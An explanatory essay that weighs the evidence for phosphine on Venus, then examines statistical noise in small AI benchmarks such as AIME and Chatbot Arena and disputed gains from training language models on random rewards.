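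The two results are closer than they look, because Cordiner's 99% upper limit is 0.8 ppb and Greaves's team could not exclude an amount as low as 0.8 ppb at the same confidence. Greaves's team suggested that an upward spike near one of the lines had lowered Cordiner's limit. A second line only weakly confirms the first if it appears with one method of removing ripple but not with another. The new method also failed on the pair near 534 gigahertz, where sharp spikes spoiled the comparison with the sky, so it gave no further check at a separate frequency.

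### The 1978 mass spectra

NASA's Pioneer Venus probe carried a mass spectrometer through the planet's clouds in 1978. This instrument breaks gas into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Rakesh Mogul and colleagues reanalysed its data in 2021 and found peaks at 33.997 and 32.989 atomic mass units, consistent with phosphine and with phosphine that had lost a hydrogen atom.

Cordiner's group pointed out that hydrogen sulphide and its fragment have masses of 33.988 and 32.980. Each is only 0.009 units from the corresponding phosphine value, so this evidence also has an overlap problem. Bains and colleagues based the identification mainly on a peak from phosphorus itself, which no other expected fragment overlaps. They argued that phosphine is the only phosphorus gas that fits the data at that height. Cordiner's group considered the phosphorus peak only marginally significant.

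The probe's advantage is that telescope ripple can't affect its measurements. But it sampled gas at about 51 kilometres, where phosphine would produce a line far too wide for the telescope searches to detect. Phosphine at that altitude would make it more plausible that the gas exists elsewhere on Venus, but wouldn't show that it caused the narrow dip at 267 gigahertz.

### Morning and evening

Greaves's team tried to reconcile six of these results in 2023. When they arranged the results by height, the amount of phosphine seemed to fall above the clouds and rise again in the mesosphere, and no known source could explain the rise. The team then noticed that the three high values (JCMT, ALMA and Pioneer Venus) came from the morning side of Venus and the three low ones from the evening side. Venus's atmosphere rotates much faster than the planet, carrying gas from night into day and back, so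 gas on the morning side was entering sunlight, while gas on the evening side had already crossed the day side. Sunlight might therefore be destroying phosphine during the day.

With three high and three low results, chance would put all the high ones on the morning side one time in 20. That is weak evidence for a pattern noticed afterwards, especially since the team had already tried sorting the results by height. Both high telescope values depend on the single line at 267 gigahertz, and all three low values come from other lines, so a false dip at 267 gigahertz would produce the same division among the telescopes. The pattern also depends on Greaves's reading of the ALMA data, because Villanueva's limit of 1 ppb would put a low value on the morning side.

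The timing is also hard to explain. Winds at the cloud tops circle Venus in about four Earth days, so gas takes about two days to cross the day side. For phosphine to fall from 20 to 3 ppb in that time, its half-life would have to be about 18 hours. Bains's group calculated a half-life of seconds, which would leave almost no phosphine on the sunlit side in the morning or the evening.

The idea does make predictions, though, and the journal accepted the team's paper on 26 June 2023, ten days before the second JCMT-Venus campaign began. That campaign viewed the evening side and the third viewed the morning side, so phosphine should have been weak in July and stronger in August and September. In July 2025 the Royal Astronomical Society reported that the JCMT-Venus team's detections appeared to follow the day-night cycle, but it gave no measured line depths.

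A difference between those two campaigns would not be enough to identify phosphine, because Tang and colleagues found twice as much sulphur dioxide on the morning side as on the evening side, and sunlight destroys that gas too. The February 2022 campaign distinguishes phosphine from sulphur dioxide because it observed the morning side when sulphur dioxide was almost absent.

| Campaign | Side viewed | Sulphur dioxide (ppb) | Dip if sunlight destroys phosphine | Dip from sulphur dioxide alone, compared with 2017 |
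|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | morning | 0 ± 2 | deep | about 0% |
| July 2023 | evening | 23 ± 3 | shallow | about 10% |
| August–September 2023 | morning | 46 ± 3 | deep | about 20% |

Clements's review *Venus, Phosphine and the Possibility of Life* (2023) predicts instead that if phosphine comes from chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere that add hydrogen or remove oxygen, its amount should fall when sulphur dioxide and water rise. The new data complicate this test, because water was highest in the campaign with the least sulphur dioxide. If the two gases change in opposite directions, phosphine can't have a strong inverse relationship with both. Before comparing the campaigns, the team would have to say which gas it expects to have that relationship with phosphine.

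## Reasoning gains on 30-question mathematics tests

Claims that a new training method improves a language model's mathematical reasoning are often based on a score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with two 15-question papers each year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it and lucky guesses are rare. Each of the year's 30 questions is worth 3.3 percentage points.

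Suppose a model scores 50% before the new training and 60% afterwards. The formula for right-or-wrong answers gives standard errors of 9.1 and 8.9 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(9.1² + 8.9²), or 12.8 points, so the 10-point gain is 0.8 sigma. Noise alone would produce a gain at least that large 22% of the time. For the same gain to reach 2 sigma, the test would need about 200 questions, or more than six years of AIME papers.

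That calculation assumes that each model answered every question once and that the two models were given different questions. Researchers can improve on this by giving both models the same questions several times and comparing their results question by question.

### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from the likely continuations. It may therefore solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next. Miller writes the score on question i as

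s_i = x_i + ε_i,

where x_i is the model's average score over many attempts at that question and ε_i is the luck of a single attempt. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its overall score is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n.

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for that model, and the term containing it is question noise, which comes from the choice of questions. E(σ²) is the average variance due to the model's random choices, and its term is answer noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise.

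Only the answer noise is divided by K, so repeated runs reduce it but not the question noise. In Miller's example, the chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives Var(x) = 1/12 and E(σ²) = 1/6. On a 30-question test, the standard errors would be as follows.

| Runs | Question noise (points) | Answer noise (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
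| 4 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

Real scores behave in a similar way. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran R1-Distill-7B, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ten times each on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It averaged 52.3% on the 2024 questions, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs, and 39.0% on the 2025 questions, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

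The 13.3-point fall is 4.9 sigma if only answer noise is counted, because averaging ten runs reduces that noise to about 2 points. The total standard error of a single run in 2024 was 9.1 points, and removing the 6.3 points of answer noise leaves √(9.1² − 6.3²), or 6.6 points, of question noise. With question noise included for both years, the fall is only 1.4 sigma. The repeated runs establish that the model did worse on the 2025 questions, but they provide little evidence of how it would do on a third set. The same model took both tests, so the 2025 questions may have been harder for it, or the 2024 ones may have been in its training data.

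Answer noise accounts for all of the error only if the test is meant to measure performance on those exact questions, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Wang therefore criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for testing AI agents, because its developers calculate confidence intervals only from the spread between runs.

Miller advises against removing answer noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. In an example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gets a question right if it would otherwise have a 60% chance, and always gets it wrong if it would otherwise have a 40% chance. This removes the answer noise but triples the question noise, Var(x), from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found the same trade-off in real scores on CRUXEval, a test of understanding computer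 code. Question noise made up most of the total at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise did at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the question noise cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

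where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. In terms of standard errors and the correlation r between the two sets of marks, this becomes

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

If two scores have a correlation of r = 0.5 and equal standard errors, the standard error of their difference equals that of one score. Wang found from more than 100,000 pairs of models that this is a good rule of thumb for many tests. Applying it raises the significance of the 10-point AIME gain from 0.8 to 1.1 sigma.

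Comparing the models question by question gives a similar answer. Questions that both models solve or both miss don't help show which is better. If the new model solves W questions that the old one missed and misses L that the old one solved, the difference is about (W − L)/√(W + L) sigma. A 10-point gain is a net win of three questions, which is 1.0 sigma if the new model has six wins and three losses, and 1.7 sigma if it has three wins and no losses.

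With so few questions, it is better to treat each question that only one model answers correctly as a coin toss and calculate the exact probability. If there are three such questions, the new model would get all three by chance one time in eight. A new model that still answered everything the old one got right would need to answer six more questions correctly, a gain of 20 percentage points, to bring that probability below 2.5%.

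Pairing doesn't reduce answer noise, because each model's answers vary independently from one attempt to the next, so it works best combined with repeated runs. For HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level. Pairing alone lowers that to 8 points, as does averaging repeated runs alone, but doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive stages of training raised the paired difference on SWE-bench Verified from 1.7 to 3.5 sigma.

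### Related questions and repeated answers

The formulas so far treat the questions as independent. If they come in related groups, or clusters, Miller adds a term for every pair of questions within a cluster:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)).

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all pairs i and j in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the error grows. For clusters of equal size m whose scores have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

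MGSM, a school mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The formula then implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. DeepSeek averaged its AIME scores over 64 runs, which gives 1,920 answers to 30 questions. Treating the answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points at a score of 50%, compared with 5.4 points in the table above.

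### Perfect scores on short tests

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent values roughly follows a Gaussian distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works on short tests by simulating 80,000 sets of results from models of known ability. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The correction for clusters also gave intervals that were too narrow on small datasets.

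For a model that scores 50% on 30 questions, the choice of method matters little. The usual interval is plus or minus 17.9 points, and the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is plus or minus 16.8. The problem is greatest at 0% and 100%, where p(1 − p) is zero and the usual interval has no width at all. For a perfect score on n questions, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is

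n/(n + 3.84).

When a model answers every question correctly, the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 80% on a single 15-question AIME paper and 89% on a full year's 30 questions. A model that gets all 30 right may therefore be no better than one that gets 28.

This matters more now, because the strongest models of 2026 answer nearly every AIME question correctly, so the test can hardly separate them. Harder tests have replaced it, but many are also small. FrontierMath, which more than 60 mathematicians helped to write, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that some categories have fewer than three. Wang considers whether difficulty can make up for small numbers. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object to a sample of one, because the prior chance of success was close to zero. But once models solve some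 of a test's questions and miss others, the usual statistics of small samples apply.

Ben Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, asks what error bars add on a test as small as AIME, and complains that nobody has explained how the statistical rules at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, improve the papers. Recht has a point about the assumptions behind error bars, since the AIME organisers don't draw their questions at random from a pool. But R1-Distill-7B's score fell 13 points between two actual years of the test, which shows how much a score can change with the questions.

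In 2024 Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests, though Meta's Llama 3 report was an exception. Wang objects that the Llama 3 report used unpaired intervals, which are too wide for comparing models. The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics* describes a review of 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024. Nearly all of the papers had at least one weakness, but the review mainly examined whether tests measure what they are said to measure.

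### Retesting the published gains

Hochlehnert's team wanted to know how many published gains would remain if all models were evaluated the same way. They began with nine small open models and ran each 20 times, changing the random seed, the number that sets the sequence of random choices, on every run. The tests were AIME 2024, the 40-question AMC 2023 competition, and MATH500, which has 500 questions.

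The paper reports a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points. A value of 15 can't be right for AIME, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered questions is at most 9.1 points, which occurs when the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. The AIME 2024 standard deviations in the paper's main results are no higher than 8.9, so 15 points is probably the difference between the best and worst runs.

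The team then changed one setting at a time:

- Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but less stable ones.
- Changing top-p, which limits the model to its likelier continuations, moved them by up to 8 points.
- Shorter limits on the length of an answer lowered scores, because some models ran out of room before finishing.
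- Leaving out the standard chat format lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions.
- Switching between two evaluation programs made no difference to one model and changed another's AIME score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

The team also reports that the same model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, and another's by up to 6. Much of this could be answer noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, averages of ten runs have a standard error of 1.9, and five such averages will typically span 4.4 points, and more than 7.3 points one time in 20. Tiny differences in arithmetic between chips can change a word early in a long answer and therefore the rest of the answer, which has the same effect as a new seed. The results show that fixing the seed doesn't make a score reproducible, but they are weaker evidence that some machines give consistently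 higher scores.

For the main comparison, the team ran each model ten times on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using the same software and type of machine, with the best settings for each model. Most of the disputed methods used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Others used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The bracketed sigma values in the table come from the published spread between runs and include only answer noise.

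| Model | Training | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | reinforcement | +0.2 (0.1) | −1.0 (−0.5) |
| II-Thought | reinforcement | +3.3 (1.4) | +1.7 (0.8) |
| STILL-3 | reinforcement | +6.0 (2.6) | +1.7 (0.7) |
| FastCuRL | reinforcement | +7.6 (3.7) | +4.7 (2.3) |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement | +8.3 (3.2) | +8.0 (3.7) |
| Oat-Zero-7B | reinforcement | +7.3 (4.7) | +0.1 (0.1) |
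| LIMR | reinforcement | +10.0 (6.4) | −0.9 (−0.6) |
| OpenThinker-7B | supervised | +18.2 (8.2) | +18.7 (10.6) |

OpenThinker's gain is by far the most secure, since it was large and nearly the same on both sets of questions. The team found that supervised fine-tuning generally held up well. Of the five reinforcement methods in the table that started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, they accepted only DeepScaleR as a robust improvement. They also accepted Open Reasoner Zero, a reinforcement-trained model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It beat the standard instruction-trained version of that Qwen model by 7.4 and 8.4 points.

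The team is too harsh in arguing that gains on the 1.5-billion-parameter model are insignificant because they fall within the spread of that model's own runs. The spread is a fair test of a single run, but an average of ten runs is √10, or 3.2, times more precise. By that standard, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR clearly beat the original model on the 2024 questions. STILL-3's gain of 2.6 sigma is less convincing, because the table contains 16 comparisons and noise would produce at least one gain that large about 7% of the time.

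The team attributes the weaker results on AIME 2025 to overfitting, meaning that the methods had adapted too closely to AIME 2024. This is plausible for LIMR and Oat-Zero, whose gains vanished. FastCuRL's gains on the two tests differ by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so there is little evidence of any difference. Even for LIMR, the whole 2024 gain was three questions, and question noise or contamination could also explain why it didn't recur.

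Differences in test settings, including settings that made the comparison score too low, are a likelier cause of the shrunken gains than unlucky seeds. The original tests used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and answer limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words). Unlucky seeds can't explain why so many published gains shrank, because the developers of 12 of the 21 models that Hochlehnert and colleagues list had averaged at least 16 runs. Open-RS used 32, which would reduce answer noise to about 1 point, yet Hochlehnert and colleagues couldn't reproduce the 10 to 15% gains its developers reported.

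A real gain can reflect different changes in a model. DeepScaleR's training added 9.0 points on AIME 2024 when the model had one attempt at each question, but only 0.2 when it had ten attempts and needed one success. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve sometimes. For s1.1-7B, a model trained on worked solutions, the gain rose from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten, which suggests that it learned to solve questions it could not solve before.

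All these runs also used a single trained copy of each model. Training is partly random, so a second copy made by the same method would differ, and supporting a claim about the method rather than a single model takes several training runs. When Wang compared copies trained with different seeds, one test showed more statistically significant differences than chance would produce and another showed fewer.

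### Picking the best run

Averaging ten runs reduces noise, but reporting the best of ten biases the score upward. If the runs are equally good and their scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the best of two is on average 0.6 sigma above the mean, the best of ten 1.5 sigma, and the best of 50 about 2.2 sigma. For R1-Distill-7B on AIME 2024, where sigma is 6.3 points, choosing the best of ten runs would add an average of 9.7 points without any change to the model.

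Trying several prompts, settings or training checkpoints and keeping the highest score also inflates the result. Hochlehnert's team recommends tuning the temperature separately for each model. If 11 temperatures were equally good, picking the highest score would add about 3 points, even with each score averaged over ten runs. Most of that cancels if researchers tune both models in a comparison the same way, but not if they tune only the new one.

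### The Chatbot Arena dispute

In 2025, a public dispute about selection arose over Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. A 100-point lead predicts winning about 64% of the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, they found that this practice could raise a model's rating substantially, though the paper gives the increase as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for 20 versions in another.

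They also tested the site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

The leaderboard's operators, Arena, replied that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. They also objected to the simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note with the same objections, explains that the simulation drew ratings from a Gaussian distribution whose arbitrary width determined the size of the result. In the operators' own simulation, picking the best of 50 identical models, each with 3,000 votes, added about 11 points.

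A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, and the best of 50 would be 2.2 times that, or 14 points, above the mean. The 17-point gap between the identical copies was also ordinary noise. If their error bars of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the gap is 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. Singh and colleagues could reply that this noise supports their argument, because a company that may submit twice and publish once can keep the lucky result.

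Much of the disagreement is about versions that really differ. The operators say that a benchmark should help companies find their best model, and the simulation mixed this kind of selection with selection for luck. But the best version on Chatbot Arena is the one its voters like most, which may not be the best at other tasks. A company with 27 attempts also has an advantage over a company with one, even if every rating is accurate. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the operators' first response for ignoring this incentive, and argued that hiding the other scores also deprives the public of useful information.

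Singh's team asked the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and suggested limiting each company to three versions at a time. The operators instead planned to label a rating provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to remove the label once the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Only the old votes carry the selection bias. If the site pools 3,000 of them with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the bias remains, so an 11-point advantage would still be about 7 points when the label was removed.

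## Gains from training on random rewards

A model's mathematics score can rise by far more than noise would explain, even when the training method credited with the gain had little to do with it. The clearest example comes from reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model attempts each training problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Over hundreds of rounds, the training algorithm makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

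The usual algorithm, GRPO, grades each attempt against the others at the same problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in such rewards, give the formula. An attempt with reward r_i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

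### Taking away the correct answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward for correct answers with less and less informative ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of Alibaba's mathematics models, for 300 steps with each reward and tested it on the 500 MATH500 questions. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
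|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin toss tells the model nothing about mathematics. Gupta and Joshi measure how informative a reward is by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that don't. If every answer has the same chance γ of a reward, then ρ⁺ = γ and ρ⁻ = 1 − γ, so J is zero whatever the value of γ. Shao's team tried chances of 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1%, and each raised the score by 15 to 20 points. With a chance of zero, the score stayed where it was.

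Noise can't explain a gain of 21.4 points. Even if the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 3.0 points, so the gain is about 7 sigma.

The coin-toss run is a null test of the reward. The team removed the supposed cause of the gain and kept the rest of the recipe, and about three-quarters of the gain still appeared. Snellen's team ran a similar test when it applied the ALMA fit at frequencies with no known line. In both cases, the result appeared without its supposed cause, so the result alone is poor evidence for that cause.

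Snellen's false lines did not correspond to any gas on Venus, but the randomly rewarded model did answer about 107 more questions correctly, and only the cause of its gain is in doubt. In this respect, the random reward is more like a placebo in a drug trial, where patients may recover, but not because of the drug.

Subtracting the gain from random rewards, like the placebo effect in a drug trial, leaves 7.7 points for rewarding correct answers. This is only a rough estimate, because the two kinds of training changed the model in different ways and their effects may not be additive.

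Random rewards also failed to improve most other models. Meta's Llama models and OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly level or got worse. Even Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models responded more reliably to the other rewards than to random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with a related algorithm. Reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered the model's final MATH500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but reversing half of them, which makes J zero, stopped it from learning.

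### Python code that nobody runs

Shao's team attributed the gain to habits the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of its answers in ordinary language. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

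The team tracked individual questions through the first 150 steps of the random-reward run, which brought the score to 65.0%. On about 140 questions the model had switched from words to code, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. By the published percentages, these questions account for about 64 of the net gain of 78 correct answers. The training made the model use code more often but apparently did not make it better at using code, since accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%, on questions where it used code both before and after.

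A direct test supports this account. Forcing every answer to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python raised the score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4. Amplifying a habit helps only if the habit improves the model's answers, which would explain why random rewards worked on so few models.

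Code can't fully explain the gains, though. The team changed three of the rewards to give no credit to any answer containing Python. The gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, as expected. But the gain from rewarding wrong answers was as large as before on MATH500, and rewarding correct answers still raised the score. The model also tended to repeat itself, and a reward for avoiding repetition raised its score too.

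### How random rewards can favour old habits

GRPO's advantages average zero, so random rewards should not push the model in any particular direction. Shao's team attributed the push that occurs anyway to clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change between one batch of attempts and the next. The limit in their experiments was 20% either way. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, the algorithm ignores further rewards for it but still applies penalties, so on average it pushes the probability back down. After a fall of more than 20%, it does the reverse.

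Clipping restrains a token once its probability passes 1.2 times its starting value. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but one that starts at 0.85 never does, because its limit would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random changes therefore tend to strengthen tokens that were already likely.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same tendency in a much simpler problem, a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the model favoured at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, behaved as theory predicts.

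The evidence from the language model is less clear. Shao's team removed clipping in three ways, and on average none of them produced a meaningful gain from random rewards. But two of the three also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which might explain the lack of gains. The third only switched clipping off, and its results varied widely, with some runs reaching high scores by chance.

In December 2025, Chen et al., in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agreed that clipping makes a model's answers more predictable, but found that greater predictability alone doesn't improve them. They proposed that random rewards do less harm to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

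### Test questions in the training data

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions.

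The team repeated the exercise on other benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 questions from AIME 2024, but none from two sets published after the model, AIME 2025 and the 100 questions in a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench. If the model had just been guessing well, it would have completed some of the newer questions too, so this is strong evidence that MATH500 had leaked into its training data.

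It is weaker evidence that the leak caused the gain from random rewards. Shao's results suggest it did, since random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while rewards other than those for correct answers changed AIME 2025 scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But each test has only 30 questions, so the comparison is between a gain of about three questions and a gain of at most about one.

Wu's group therefore built a test that no model could have memorised. A program generated arithmetic expressions that used random numbers and took between 1 and 20 steps to solve. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards brought steady improvement at both 5 and 10 steps. Random rewards made training unstable, with at best small gains on the 5-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

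Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause of the original gain. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help on every task, but it changed more than the risk of contamination. It used long calculations instead of varied competition questions, and it changed the correct reward to a sliding scale based on how close the answer came. A habit that helps with MATH500 may not help much with long arithmetic, so Shao's explanation could also predict the failure.

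The two explanations also overlap, because Wu's group used the clipping argument to explain how random rewards lead a model to produce memorised answers. On this view, clipping explains why random rewards change the model, and the dispute is over whether the change strengthens memorised answers or more general methods.

One of Shao's examples suggests that the model used a general method. When asked to write 999 in base six, the model wrote suitable code but predicted the wrong output. When the team changed the number to 1,000, it wrote the same code and got the answer right, so it could not have been reciting the original answer. But when the team reworded the problem as a story, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised a style of solution for a familiar type of question.

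*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination isn't necessary for such effects. Its experiments included two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, on which the models were already strong but showed no sign of having seen the questions. The model's existing ability at the task mattered more than whether the test had leaked.

### Comparison scores that were too low

The size of a gain also depends on the score measured before training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported scores for the untrained models well below those in official releases or standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in someone else's test. Better prompts, a recommended temperature or a program that extracts answers more reliably could produce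 the same improvement without any training.

Shao's team published figures that show how much the prompt matters for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training.

| Prompt | MATH500 score (%) | Answers in a readable format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, used in the main experiments | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| The words "Math Problem" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Hochlehnert's | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's, from another research group | 63.2 | 85.4 |
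| Meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

Prompting with the typesetters' filler text added 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as training on random rewards did. The team acknowledged that other random text does not always help, so the gain from this prompt is partly luck.

Format probably accounts for some of the low starting score. With the default prompt, the marking program could not read about a fifth of the answers. If it counted all of those as wrong, the model got 63% of its readable answers right (49.4/78.9). The same accuracy on the unreadable answers would have added about 13 points, close to the 13.8-point gain from rewarding boxed answers. That is probably an upper estimate, since answers that were never boxed may also have been wrong for other reasons. Format also doesn't explain why "Math Problem" gave a higher score than the default with fewer readable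 answers.

*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a rule in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation program for questions whose correct answer is a letter from A to E. If the usual extraction finds no such letter, the program looks for one elsewhere in the text. A change in wording alone can therefore raise or lower a model's score.

The gain from random rewards looks much smaller with the better prompts. Shao's team found that training runs with the default, "Math Problem" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts converged to similar scores. If a random-reward run ends at about 70.8% with any of them, the gain over SimpleRL-Zoo's starting score is 7.6 points (about 2.6 sigma) instead of 21.4 points (7 sigma).

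*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500. Chandak's group questioned this claim too. In Shao's tests, simply prompting with the sentence about Python raised the same model from 36.2% to 60.4%, so a change of prompt could produce nearly two-thirds of that gain.

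*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that the original results hold across several prompts. Chandak's criticism is also limited because the group compared published scores and did not retest the trained models. A better test might have raised the models' scores after training as well as before it.

Every run began from the same 49.4%, so a low starting score doesn't affect the difference between the gains from correct and random rewards. Researchers who report only the gain from correct rewards may be measuring the effect of a poor prompt. Adding a random-reward run with the same prompt would show how much of the gain appears without correct rewards.

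Shao and colleagues have become more cautious about what the gains mean. In their first version, they suggested that the training brought out useful reasoning learned earlier. In their February 2026 revision, they gave clipping a larger role and warned that large gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Repeating the control in 2026

Researchers were still debating the cause in 2026. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorisation, arguing that training on random or incorrect rewards switches a model from reasoning to recalling answers. To study this switch, the paper treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes part of the conclusion, because a model that improved for any other reason would show the same pattern.

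*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative comparison. It tests two saved copies of OLMo-2 from the model's original training on newly generated arithmetic problems. One copy was saved at the end of general training on mostly web text, and the other slightly later, after the developers had begun adding selected material aimed at particular tasks.

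The team trained both copies on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times for each of two sets of answers.

| Source of the answers | Copy in training | Starting score (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier copy | later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later copy | earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
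| Later copy | later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

Mao and colleagues argued that Chen's explanation could not account for the difference between the copies, because both received the same wrong answers with the same accidental rewards. Something about the model itself must also matter.

When the later copy trained on the earlier copy's answers, however, a single run accounted for nearly all of the apparent advantage. The 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total. The best run gained 66.5 of those points, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 each on average. The result with the later copy's own answers is firmer, since the average gain is still 11.7 points without the best run.

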